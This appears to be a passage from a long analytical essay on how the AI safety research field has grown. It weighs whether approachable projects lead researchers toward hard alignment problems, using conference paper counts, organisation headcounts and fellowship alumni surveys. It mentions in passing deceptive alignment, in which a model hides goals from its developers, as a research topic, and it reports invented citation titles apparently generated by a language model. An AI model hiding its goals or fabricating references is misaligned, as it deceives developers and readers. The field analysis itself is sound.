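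A bigger field helps the hard problems only if the people in charge of it want theorists. Hendrycks and Woodside are sceptical of mathematical approaches to deep learning, and compare them to the years that very clever people spent treating computer vision as applied mathematics without solving it. If the field grows by attracting researchers who agree with them, those researchers will eventually sit on its hiring committees, and its reputation will depend on results that the rest of machine learning admires. Theory's share could then fall from 20% to 1% as the field grows tenfold, which would halve the number of theorists.

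Bergal's argument has a related weakness. She counts everyone who enters the field, but recruiting a recruiter does nothing for the hard problems until someone in that chain of recruits works on one. She also lists ways recruiting can do harm, such as misrepresenting key ideas, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who make the field worse. She thinks the benefits have outweighed these harms so far.

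### Who has gone on to hard problems

Bergal tells the career stories of nine people. Five now award grants, run programmes or events, or make videos. The other four (Nanda, Hobbhahn, Kaufman and Gabriel Wu) work in technical research.

Hobbhahn's career is the closest match to the recruiting argument. He says that MATS gave him time to develop a research agenda, and that Apollo would definitely not exist without it. He left the program thinking that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developers', and that nobody was building tests for it. On Hubinger's list, this is work on a hard problem. But MATS did not bring Hobbhahn into the field, though it may have decided what he did there. Someone handed him Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he took his machine learning degrees to prepare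 for safety work.

Wu went from a mechanistic interpretability bootcamp and an internship at Redwood to working with ARC, as the argument predicts. Several people then persuaded him to join OpenAI, where he works on alignment. Kidd's mentor at MATS was Wentworth, the critic of streetlighting. Kidd sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and he now directs it. Nanda, Wu and Kidd all spent time in or near theoretical work and then moved to something else.

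We can't tell from these stories how often that happens. Bergal chose them to show how people enter the field, and she picked people whose work is at least somewhat legible, which would tend to exclude anyone now doing obscure theory. They do show that the contacts and job offers that could lead someone from experiments to theory can also lead them from theory to experiments.

The people most likely to move to hard problems may be those who needed the least recruiting. Cotra argued that it matters who does the work and why, because someone worried about long-term risk will keep steering towards the questions that bear on it, while an engineer who uses human feedback to improve Facebook's news feed probably won't. Yudkowsky strongly agreed with that part of her draft. If they are right, many of those who switch will have cared about the hard problems before their first project, and some would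 have started there if they hadn't been offered anything easier. The switching rate would then fall as programmes reached people less interested in the hard problems, so doubling a programme's size would less than double the number of people who move to them. Programmes could check this by asking entrants on the first day what they would most like to work on and why, then comparing how often people with different answers move to hard problems.

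## How approachable projects could keep people from hard problems

John Wentworth used to hope that alignment research would settle on shared methods and then speed up. By December 2024 he had given up on this, and in *The Field of AI Alignment* he tried to explain why most researchers were working on what he considers the wrong things. He takes that judgment as given in the essay and refers readers who disagree to earlier posts. His two explanations concern which researchers are still in the field after a few years, and what a researcher does in the first few seconds after running into a hard problem.

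### Alice leaves and Bob stays

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, with computer science degrees from a mid-ranking university. Each joins a fellowship or gets a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bob spends his on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge answers they would struggle to check alone. By the end Alice understands much better why ELK is hard, but she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

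Alice might instead have kept going until she burned out, or until her funders noticed that she had produced nothing. Either way, nobody has behaved unreasonably. The funders can see that Bob is producing something but have no good way to measure how much his work helps humanity survive, so they reward what they can see. One commenter on the essay had been in Alice's position, making several months-long attempts at the hard version of the problem, alone and without funding, and burning out every time.

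A small calculation shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Suppose 50 people a year start on approachable projects and 50 start on hard problems. Each year 10% of the people on approachable projects give up, and so do 50% of those on hard problems. These rates are made up, and for now nobody moves between the groups.

| After this many yearly intakes | On approachable projects | On hard problems |
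|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 205 | 97 |
| 10 | 326 | 100 |
| Eventually | 500 | 100 |

The approachable group ends up with 50/0.1 = 500 researchers and the hard-problem group with 50/0.5 = 100. Five in every six researchers then do approachable work, although newcomers chose the two kinds equally often. Anyone who saw only the final numbers would probably conclude that newcomers avoid hard problems. If half of the people who give up on hard problems move to approachable work instead of leaving, 75 people a year join the approachable group and it grows to 750.

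This doesn't yet show that approachable projects take anyone away from hard problems. Without them, the hard-problem group would still gain 50 people and lose half its members each year, so it would still settle at 100. Approachable projects shrink it only if some of the people who start on them would otherwise have started on hard problems. If ten of the 50 who start on approachable projects each year would have, the group would have settled at 120, so the projects reduced it by 20 people. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the gap of 400.

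A high leaving rate may also be healthy. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems each year. Five of them can make progress, and 10% of people like them leave each year. The other 45 can't make progress, and 90% of people like them leave each year. There will then be 50 people of each sort at any time, and the leaving rate for the whole group will be 50%, as in the example. Almost everyone who leaves is an Alice who was right to go, and the people who can make progress stay for ten years on average. But the same 50% could also include many people who only needed another year of funding. A programme would have to ask people why they left to find out which was happening.

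Wentworth concedes that, under this model, the easy things could still be the right ones to work on. If selection fills a field with easy work whether or not that work is valuable, then how common it is isn't evidence of its value, and his argument about its value has to rest on his other posts.

### Theories that suit the companies

Wentworth thinks AI companies select among safety theories in much the same way. He imagines Sam, a chief executive who wants to win the race to build very capable AI and also needs a safety strategy. Sam may want political cover, or he may be sincerely worried but bad at noticing when he is rationalising. He consults two respected thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks that alignment is very difficult and that racing is incompatible with it. Paul's view can be stretched to mean that racing is sometimes good. Sam adopts Paul's view, but the version that spreads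 through his company favours racing more than Paul does.

The names clearly allude to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Christiano, but Wentworth gives no evidence about how any real company chose its strategy. The pressure he describes is still plausible. Thomas Kwa, a safety researcher who gave the essay a negative score in a review a year later, agreed that people at AI companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy.

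One commenter thought companies could keep people from hard problems without anybody rationalising. Their safety teams do work that needs a lot of engineering, so they hire very good engineers. These engineers can make immediate progress on problems somebody else has defined, and can go a long time without asking whether those problems matter for AI much more capable than people. This probably describes ordinary hiring better than Sam's meetings do, and it would affect far more careers.

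### Carol turns back

Wentworth argues that selection can't be the only cause, because he sees individual newcomers move towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. His example is Carol, who starts reading about ELK. She notices that if an AI system tampers with the sensors well enough, nobody can detect that anything is wrong. Researchers then can't try something, see it fail and fix it, and they have no reliable signal to train on. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she goes back to something easier.

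Carol justifies her choice of project afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem simpler and say the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version is still useful progress, or that she only wants to help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether her work helps with AI much smarter than people, because everyone around her acts as if it does. He expects that if someone argued her out of one reason, she would find another.

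The closest he comes to evidence is a workshop in which participants had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. He reports that, like Carol, they very reliably added an assumption and called the problem impossible without it. That is suggestive, but the puzzles had known solutions, and ELK may not have one.

Under the essay, one commenter asked whether researchers really do this, since pointing out a new difficulty tends to win respect in the field. Another answered that they certainly do, and that five years earlier people would say openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends. Someone who had met 100 to 200 people working on AI safety said that few of them faced the hard problems and fewer still tried anything. A commenter who teaches people how to think was more hopeful, saying that students usually go quiet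 when they have no idea how to proceed, and that this seems to be when the real thinking starts.

These are impressions, and the explanation is hard to test. Two of Carol's reasons are positions that others hold after a lot of thought. Cotra argued at length that an easier version of the problem would be useful, and Hubinger wants AI systems to do much of the remaining research but also wants people working on the hard parts now. If a researcher who flinched and one who thought it through give the same reasons, you can't tell from the reasons which of them flinched. One reviewer called the essay armchair psychologising about why opponents fail to agree. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth praises, wrote a parody in which John, a physicist turned alignment researcher, picks the style of criticism that requires the least understanding of other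 people's work.

One commenter's experience counts against the claim that people will always find another excuse. In a later discussion of the essay, this commenter, who shares Wentworth's worries, reported that experimenters were often receptive to detailed conversations about how their work might fail, and that some changed direction. The commenter thought critics such as Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen mostly repeat a general objection without connecting it to the research in question. If that is right, some of the people Wentworth takes to be flinching may never have heard how the objection applies to their own work.

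Bob may never have intended to work on a hard problem, whereas Carol had started on one and left. Data on fellowship alumni would miss her departure if she had never been a fellow. But approachable projects are to blame for it only if she would otherwise have stayed with ELK, and without them she might have gone to work for a bank.

### Is easier work a mistake?

Kwa's main objection is that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people sensibly choosing problems they can solve, though he grants that real streetlighting happens too. Suppose solving one problem would be worth 1,000 units, and a year of one person's work raises the chance of solving it by 0.01 percentage points, so that the year is worth 0.1 units. If solving a second problem is worth only 10 units but a year's work raises the chance by five percentage points, the year is worth 0.5 units, and the person should choose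 the second problem. Wentworth could accept the arithmetic and still disagree, because he thinks most easier work contributes nothing to aligning AI much smarter than people. If that is true of the second problem, solving it is worth zero, however tractable it is.

Kwa also thinks researchers can stay on a problem for too long. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. The lists Wentworth links to are all different, and Christiano once published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. Most of these theorists must be wrong about something important, so a researcher who refuses to be distracted may be persisting with an irrelevant problem or a hopeless method. Kwa guesses that such persistence has historically done as much damage among alignment researchers as streetlighting, and points to how little progress many of the leading agendas of 2018 have made.

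Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared alignment research to research on making AI more capable. Many specialists in language and vision used to insist that neural networks only imitated the surface of intelligence. They were right that early networks were bad at simple reasoning, but wrong to conclude that the networks were no progress towards real intelligence. Gao also thinks that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, do nothing to bring about general AI, and yet the field advances alarmingly fast. Most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway, so poor work and bad incentives don't prove that a field has no good work.

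Wentworth replied that he could accept a field in which 90% of the work was poor. His objection was that in alignment the poor work is also the work that spreads and wins followers. Gao answered that the same thing had happened in capabilities research. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody noticed the paper on scaling laws, which measured how language models improve as they get bigger, though both turned out to be important.

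Wentworth's test for whether easier work counts as progress is whether it will still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem, which will change many things that nobody can predict now. Gao named four kinds of work that he thought might pass, including training models to misbehave in order to study the fault, and finding ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Wentworth thought all four, as researchers actually do them, were basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than people, apart from some of the mathematics of how networks learn, though he granted that alarming demonstrations might help politically. He is more favourable to interpretability, which he doesn't count as the same sort of work. The planted-secret project needs both deliberately trained models and a method of questioning them, so Wentworth would probably judge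 that it fails the test, and Gao that it passes.

The two disagree about the value of the work, so better data on careers would not change either one's mind. Gao could accept that Alice leaves and Bob stays, and still consider it a good outcome. One commenter took this view, saying it seems fine for Alice to move to governance and for Bob to make gradual progress on debate, even if the field neglects the hardest problem as a result.

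Gietelink Oldenziel thinks mathematical research on alignment is neglected and possibly crucial, but he calls blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly. He considers research on debate vitally important, and thinks frightening demonstrations have probably influenced policy far more than long conceptual essays. He also expects that theory will succeed only by engaging with ordinary experiments, and that antagonising experimenters makes it harder to win support for theory. Someone replied that mainstream work may be valuable, but so many people already do it that one more theorist would add more than one more mainstream researcher. This position is easier to defend than Wentworth's because it doesn't depend on anyone's research being worthless.

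A more sympathetic reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* found its account of flinching insightful but questioned its premise that good research comes from confronting the problem directly. The reviewer argued that people with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity, and preferred to think of alignment as a science that seeks deep understanding rather than an attempt to solve one big problem. On this view, a count of the people working on hard problems would be of little use.

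### Who the newcomers are

Some of Wentworth's claims are about careers, and these are easier to settle with evidence. He blames much of the streetlighting on where the field recruits. He says most people arrive through student clubs connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He describes the clubs' members as fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, and he thinks they are too inexperienced to see a way into the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past the doctorate.

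Kwa said this description of fellows was wrong, and a commenter answering from MATS's side gave figures. Only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. About half were students of any kind, and the rest were working professionals. Student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, the LessWrong forum and 80,000 Hours.

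These figures correct Wentworth's picture of fellows, but they don't show whether fellows can make progress on ELK. An engineer with ten years' experience could be as stuck on it as an undergraduate. The figures also don't quite settle where people first heard about the field. Someone who joined a student club at 20 might apply to MATS at 26 because a friend recommended it, then name the friend in a survey. A quarter of the people Bergal's team surveyed in 2023 named a university group among their main influences, though that survey probably overstates the effect.

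Other commenters doubted that technical knowledge is what newcomers lack. One, aysja, thinks the hard problems require an unusual willingness to stay confused, and notes that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. If aysja is right, requiring a plan with outputs and dates, as MATS does a month into its in-person phase, would put off some of the people best suited to the hard problems. Wentworth answered that he cares about broad technical knowledge because people usually start to make progress on a hard problem by spotting an analogy with something they already know.

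Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, offered a different reason for the shortage of people on foundational problems. MIRI started the agent foundations programme and was its best-known advocate. In her account, when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that anything similar was doomed. Its extreme pessimism also gave them an easy way out, because if MIRI was right, nothing they did would matter, so they might as well assume it was wrong. Theory could have lost people for these reasons without any approachable projects, and counts of researchers by topic would look the same whichever was the cause.

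A doctoral student in physics commented under the essay that they expected AI to kill everyone and wanted to find out whether they could help. The only route they knew was MATS, and they feared it would lead to streetlighting. Benson-Tilsen agreed. He thought a fellowship would use up the student's energy and hope, and surround them with people asking which organisation to apply to and how to extend their funding. He suggested that with perhaps $30,000 a year the student could start thinking about alignment from scratch. Another commenter replied that the student was doing physics anyway, so the field would lose nothing even if the MATS project was useless, and the student would meet people to argue with about which problems matter.

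Both replies depend on what the student would otherwise do. Benson-Tilsen compares the fellowship with a year of independent thinking about alignment, while his opponent compares it with staying in physics. Nobody had offered the student the $30,000, so the opponent's comparison was the realistic one at the time. A funder who could offer the money would have to take Benson-Tilsen's comparison more seriously.

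### When solving a problem could do harm

On the argument so far, approachable work is at worst worthless, but Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that some of it may be harmful. Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government officials understand it well enough that they would probably not deploy an AI, or allow others to, while the problem remained unsolved. They may go ahead despite an illegible problem because they haven't noticed it or don't understand it.

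Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay deployment. Suppose a company has a very capable AI nearly ready, and its leaders will hold it back until researchers solve one legible problem, which will take eight years. An illegible problem needs ten years, so the AI comes out two years too early. If a wave of newcomers helps finish the legible problem in five years, the AI comes out five years too early. If the same newcomers work on the illegible problem and finish it in seven, it is solved in time. Dai compares work on legible problems to work on making AI more capable, since both bring deployment forward. He thinks the best thing to do is make illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

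Dai worked this out after learning that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on the subject and couldn't understand why the news made him feel bad. He concluded that he really wanted more people working on the problems that decision-makers overlook.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait for legible problems to be solved before deploying AI. One pointed out that alignment problems remained openly unsolved and that no powerful person was moving to halt development. In 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter expected competitive pressure to push companies into deploying even a system with a clearly demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophe. If companies will deploy in year four regardless,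 solving a legible problem by year three makes the AI safer without bringing deployment forward.

That objection weakens both Dai's fear and his remedy. Making an obscure problem legible helps mainly because leaders would then hold back, and leaders who ignore the problems they already understand would presumably ignore a new one. Companies probably respond to some problems and not others. They may delay a release over a fault that would embarrass them within a week and ignore a more serious one that might never show up. In that case Dai's argument would apply to the first kind of problem, and researchers would need to know which problems cause delays.

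Other replies accepted that leaders might wait. One commenter distrusted any argument that people shouldn't make something better because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the familiar argument against capabilities research has the same form, and the commenter replied that capabilities research builds the dangerous thing directly. Another thought that legibility comes in degrees, so working on a half-understood problem is a good way to get leaders to understand it. One reader asked for examples and worried that Dai might draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems towards ones that people neglect for good reason. Dai pointed to a list of philosophical problems that he thought AI researchers had little interest in, and later published a list of problems he had tried to make legible over the years.

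Dai's argument is about the value of the work, not where people go after their first projects, but it affects the break-even calculation. In that calculation, the careers of people who never reach a hard problem had no weight. A funder convinced by Dai would have to give some of those careers a negative value, and might reject a programme that sent a third of its entrants on to hard problems because of what the other two thirds did.

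Dai anticipates one reply and attributes it to Christiano. Work on a legible problem, such as training today's models with human feedback, may be a prerequisite for work on a less legible one, such as supervising systems smarter than people, because it builds the necessary knowledge and skill. Dai questions whether the dependence is that strong, and asks whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Christiano's reply also holds only if enough of the people who gain the skill go on to use it on the less legible problem.

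## What the field-growth figures show

The recruiters expect a bigger field to have more people on the hard problems, while the critics say that nearly everyone ends up on something easier. Few people have tried to count. Stephen McAleese estimated the size of the field in 2022 and counted staff at safety organisations in 2025. In 2026 one team counted papers at the main machine learning conferences.

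### Papers at the main conferences

The 2026 team, which had a small grant from BlueDot Impact, covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the paper into one of four categories: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then gave each safety paper one of 17 subjects. The team published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can check the decisions.

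| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024. Researchers wrote most of the 2024 papers in the year or so after ChatGPT came out, so general excitement about language models probably explains much of the jump. Most of the growth came from people with no visible link to the safety organisations and funders that the team tracked.

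The 2026 row doesn't yet include NeurIPS, whose workshops are scheduled for 11 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026), and nobody seems to have published a count that does. Safety's share has been similar at all three conferences, so adding NeurIPS should raise the total well above 999 without changing the 8.3% share much.

The subjects, for all years together, are very uneven.

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
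|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause failures) | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards (filters and other defences around a model) | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that know more than the supervisor) | 164 | 7.0% |
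| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause it) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Seven other subjects | 192 | 8.2% |

The conferences accepted about 24 interpretability papers for each one on agent foundations, which will alarm anyone who thinks the hard problems are mostly in agent foundations. The count is much higher under Hubinger's list of hard problems. Interpretability, scalable oversight, scheming and model organisms together have 860 papers, or 37% of the total. That figure is probably too high, because he names mechanistic interpretability and the conference category is broader. Still, the share of papers on hard problems is about thirty times larger under his list than if only agent foundations counts.

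Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities and work on scheming grew from almost nothing. The team's written summary has no yearly figures for agent foundations, although anyone could calculate them from the spreadsheets the team released.

Someone should count the agent foundations papers by year, because the total of 27 is consistent with several different trends. About 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the shares in the table mostly describe the last three years. Suppose 11 of the 27 agent foundations papers appeared before 2024. The subject's share of safety papers would then have fallen from 5% to less than 1%, while its output grew from about two papers a year to about five. Those figures would support both the claim that the field was turning away from theory and the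 claim that theory had more than doubled. If all 27 appeared after 2023, both the share and the number would have risen.

### Work that never reaches a conference

The low numbers for control and model organisms are a reason for caution about the rest of the table. Redwood Research has a team working on control, and Hubinger's list includes model organisms. A review of technical safety research for the year to November 2025 listed 22 papers and posts on control alone, against nine conference papers in nearly eight years. Researchers must mostly publish this work elsewhere, or the classifier must often put it under another subject. A paper on planted secrets, for example, could count as interpretability, scheming or model organisms, but it gets only one label.

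The conference counts also miss much of the work on theory. The same reviewers listed about 30 papers and posts from one year that could reasonably count as agent foundations, including Wentworth's natural abstractions and Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents. The three conferences accepted fewer than that in the whole period. The reviewers' list is rough, since they spent only about two hours on each topic and may have listed some work twice. One reader also found three invented titles in another section, apparently generated by a language model. The reviewers said they had tried to include early and illegible research but had mostly captured work that someone could already write a paper about, so the real amount of theory is probably larger.

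Conference data misses a lot of experimental work as well. One researcher started from about 350 known safety papers, collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out those clearly about safety. The resulting database has nearly 4,000 papers since 2020, compared with 2,319 in the conference data for the same years. The researcher thinks most of the papers do little to prevent a catastrophe, and warns that the method misses blog posts. The conference data also leaves out workshop papers, and NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops this year.

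Even a perfect count of papers would exaggerate the gap in people. If an experimenter finishes two papers a year and a theorist finishes one every two years, a 24-to-1 ratio of papers reflects a 6-to-1 ratio of people. People like Wentworth's Alice, who finish with no results to publish, wouldn't appear in the count.

### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists every technical safety organisation McAleese could find, with its founding year, subject and estimated number of full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). The 70 organisations total 629 full-time equivalents, or 604 in September 2025 after excluding three that had closed. Three years earlier, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he estimated 277, which he rounded to 300. By these estimates, the technical field roughly doubled in three years.

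Three active groups in the 2025 table work on agent foundations. Dovetail Research has five people, CORAL has two and Orthogonal has one, which makes eight people, or 1.3% of the total. Including ARC's four theorists would make it 12 people, or 2%. The interpretability organisations have 122 people, about 15 times the eight in agent foundations.

The eight people counted in agent foundations in 2025 include nobody from MIRI, because McAleese records its technical research as having ended in 2024. In his 2022 table, MIRI had ten people, 3.6% of the field. If agent foundations had kept that share, it would have had about 22 people in 2025, and the loss of MIRI's ten accounts for most of the shortfall. MIRI's researchers may have gone anywhere, but the institute itself didn't switch to approachable research. McAleese lists it as a non-technical organisation, with five people doing advocacy.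 The largest visible loss to agent foundations therefore fits Kosoy's explanation, that MIRI gave up on the programme, better than Wentworth's.

The groups that remained hardly grew. According to McAleese's founding dates, Dovetail and CORAL already existed in 2022, so only Orthogonal's one person has been added since then. This counts against the hope that a bigger field will automatically employ more theorists.

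McAleese's 2022 post contains a mathematical version of that hope. He used Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how unevenly researchers publish, which says that the number of people who write X papers is

Y = C / Xⁿ

where C is the number who write just one. He found that n = 2.3 fitted six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. About 80 people had written one post, 16 had written two and six had written three. If C doubles, every one of these numbers doubles, so a field twice as big should have twice as many highly productive people. But this assumes that the newcomers resemble the people who were already there. In agent foundations, at least as far as organisations go, they evidently did not.

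### How wrong the headcounts could be

McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess of each organisation's size. The guesses can be some way off. He gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 25 people in 2022 and ten in 2025, but someone who works there said the 2025 figure should be about 18. That difference of about eight people is as large as the whole of agent foundations. Another reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with ten people and with 40, and McAleese replaced both entries with one of 30.

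The 2022 and 2025 figures behind the doubling from 300 to 600 don't count the same groups either. The 2022 figure includes 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, fellows and doctoral students. McAleese's examples were Wentworth and Hobbhahn, who was then a student. By 2025 Hobbhahn's company, Apollo, had its own row with 19 people, but Wentworth and nearly all the other independents were missing from the table. Without those 80 people, the 2022 figure is 197, and the field tripled.

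But that exaggerates the growth, some of which comes from better counting. About 140 of the 604 people in the 2025 table belong to organisations that, by McAleese's dates, already existed in 2022 but were not in his 2022 table.

Leaving out independents probably matters more for theory than for experiments, because a theorist needs less computing power and fewer colleagues, so the count of eight is better read as a minimum. The reviewers who surveyed the year to November 2025 also guessed how many people worked on each topic. Their ranges for eight theoretical topics add up to between 14 and 73, although they may have counted some people more than once and gave no figure for their agent foundations topic. That range is compatible with plex's estimate in the mid tens. A few dozen seems a better guess than eight, though it is still a small fraction of 600.

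The totals have also tended to rise with each recount. One commenter noticed that McAleese's figure for 2016 had gone from under 50 in the old post to over 100 in the new one, and suggested that he might now be undercounting by 50 to 100%. McAleese explained that he had found more organisations and had switched to a simpler model, in which each organisation has always had as many staff as it has now. The new model assigns Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010, for example. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower, at 21% a year rather than the 28% given by the old model, in which organisations started small and grew steadily. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, compared with about 50 in the new model.

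Newer figures depend heavily on how safety research is defined. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that the safety staff at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people at most (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, 2026). McAleese's table has 90 at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The reviewers guessed that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on getting models to produce the output their developers want. Whether companies have 90 or 500 people in the field depends largely on whether an engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions is doing safety research.

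Whether safety's share of AI research is growing also depends on the measure. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, safety researchers may be a falling share of all AI researchers, even though safety papers are a rising share of those the conferences accept.

### What each claim predicts

If approachable projects recruit people for the hard problems, the number working on those problems should rise some years after approachable work grows, though the share may well fall in the meantime. In the basic example, where 5% of people switch and 10% leave each year, fewer than one entrant in ten switches within two years. Three quarters of the safety papers in the conference data date from 2025 and 2026, so if their authors are mostly new to the subject, even a strong recruiting effect would hardly show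 in those papers yet.

If approachable projects divert people from hard problems, fewer researchers work on those problems than otherwise would, but their number can still grow. Suppose the number of people on hard problems rises from 20 to 30 while the number on approachable projects rises from 80 to 570. If the number on hard problems would have stayed at 20 without the projects, the projects added ten people. If it would have reached 60, because some of those 570 people would have worked on hard problems instead, the projects reduced it by 30. Every count of papers and people would be the same in both cases. The imbalance doesn't prove diversion either, because Wentworth's selection story can produce a gap of 500 to 100 with nobody diverted.

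The headcounts can still rule out some switching rates, and the illustrative 5% a year into agent foundations is very hard to reconcile with them. If the field grew by 21% a year to reach 604 people, its headcounts for the last four years add up to about 1,860, and 5% of that is 93. If people who switch stay for four years, agent foundations should therefore have about 90 people who came from other safety work. McAleese found eight people in agent foundations in total, and a generous count might reach a few dozen.

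If all eight people had switched from other safety work within the last four years, the rate would be about 0.4% a year, which is more realistic. With 10% of people leaving the field each year, the break-even displacement share would fall from one third to about 4%. Approachable projects would then add people to agent foundations only if fewer than one entrant in 25 would otherwise have started there. If the true number is 40 people instead of eight, the break-even is about 18%. Both estimates favour the projects because they assume that all of these researchers switched, when some must have started in agent foundations directly. However, shorter stays would push the rate up.

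This doesn't show that approachable projects do harm. The displacement share for agent foundations could easily be below 4%, since few newcomers may ever have considered it. Experimenters may also want to switch even though few do. Three groups with eight people in total can't have many vacancies, so someone who wanted to leave interpretability for agent foundations might not find a paid position.

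For someone who accepts Hubinger's list, the same data support the opposite conclusion. Interpretability has grown from a handful of papers to the largest subject in the field, and by that list many of the people working on it are already working on a hard problem. Someone with this view would want to know how many of the 657 papers help explain why a model behaves as it does in situations nobody can inspect, and how many address something easier under the same label. The team scored each paper on how central safety was to it, but not on how relevant it was to the risk of catastrophe. The team found that language models judge that relevance badly and that people sometimes disagree about it too.

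## Whether researchers change subject after their first projects

Headcounts show how many people work on each subject but not what those people worked on before. Finding out whether approachable projects lead to hard problems would require tracking researchers from their first project to their second and third. The fellowships have tracked some of their alumni, but mainly to see whether they stayed in AI safety.

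### Who stays in the field

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were researching alignment independently. MATS therefore reported that 78% were working on alignment.

Only 46% of the roughly 157 alumni replied, so the 78% working on alignment is 56 people. If none of the 85 or so who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. Neither extreme is likely. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, which would make 78% too high, but some alumni presumably didn't reply because they were busy with research. MATS said it was also looking up where each alumnus had ended up, since that information is usually public. When it later advertised its ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of its pre-2025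 alumni were working on AI safety or security. That is close to the survey's figure, although it covers more programmes and a wider range of work.

A 2025 survey drew 123 replies but is harder to use because its written summary and results table don't match. In the summary, MATS reports that 50% to 80% or more of respondents, depending on the cohort, worked at AI safety organisations. In the table, the share is 83% to 100%, and the cohorts add up to about 101 of 106 people. The table also lists about 86 of the 106 as working at companies that build the most advanced models. In the latest cohort, it lists 17 of 18 people at a safety organisation and all 18 at one of these companies, so either the two categories overlap almost entirely or the table contains an error.

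The summary and the table also differ on how the programme helped. In the summary, MATS ranks connections and credentials above skills, but in the table the most common single answer was better research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Both readings are defensible, since the last three answers together outnumber the first. This matters because someone could apply experimental skill to a hard problem, whereas a reference from an interpretability mentor mostly helps them get another interpretability job.

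The largest set of records covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, and is the source of the estimate that around 80% stay in AI safety. Of them, 72 (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, a smaller programme. Some of the 647 were still in their first fellowship, so the share who eventually do another must be higher. A second fellowship usually means a new mentor and a new project, so these 72 are the obvious people to check for a change of subject. Whoever hires or funds the other 89% next probably has a good deal of influence over what they work on.

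None of these figures distinguishes between subjects within AI safety. Lena, who left ELK for planted secrets, would count as a success in all of them, and so would someone who left planted secrets for ELK.

### What the alumni said they were doing

The 2024 survey also asked people to describe their work and plans, and MATS published a selection of the answers anonymously. These anecdotes can't show how common any path is, but they show that alumni went in very different directions.

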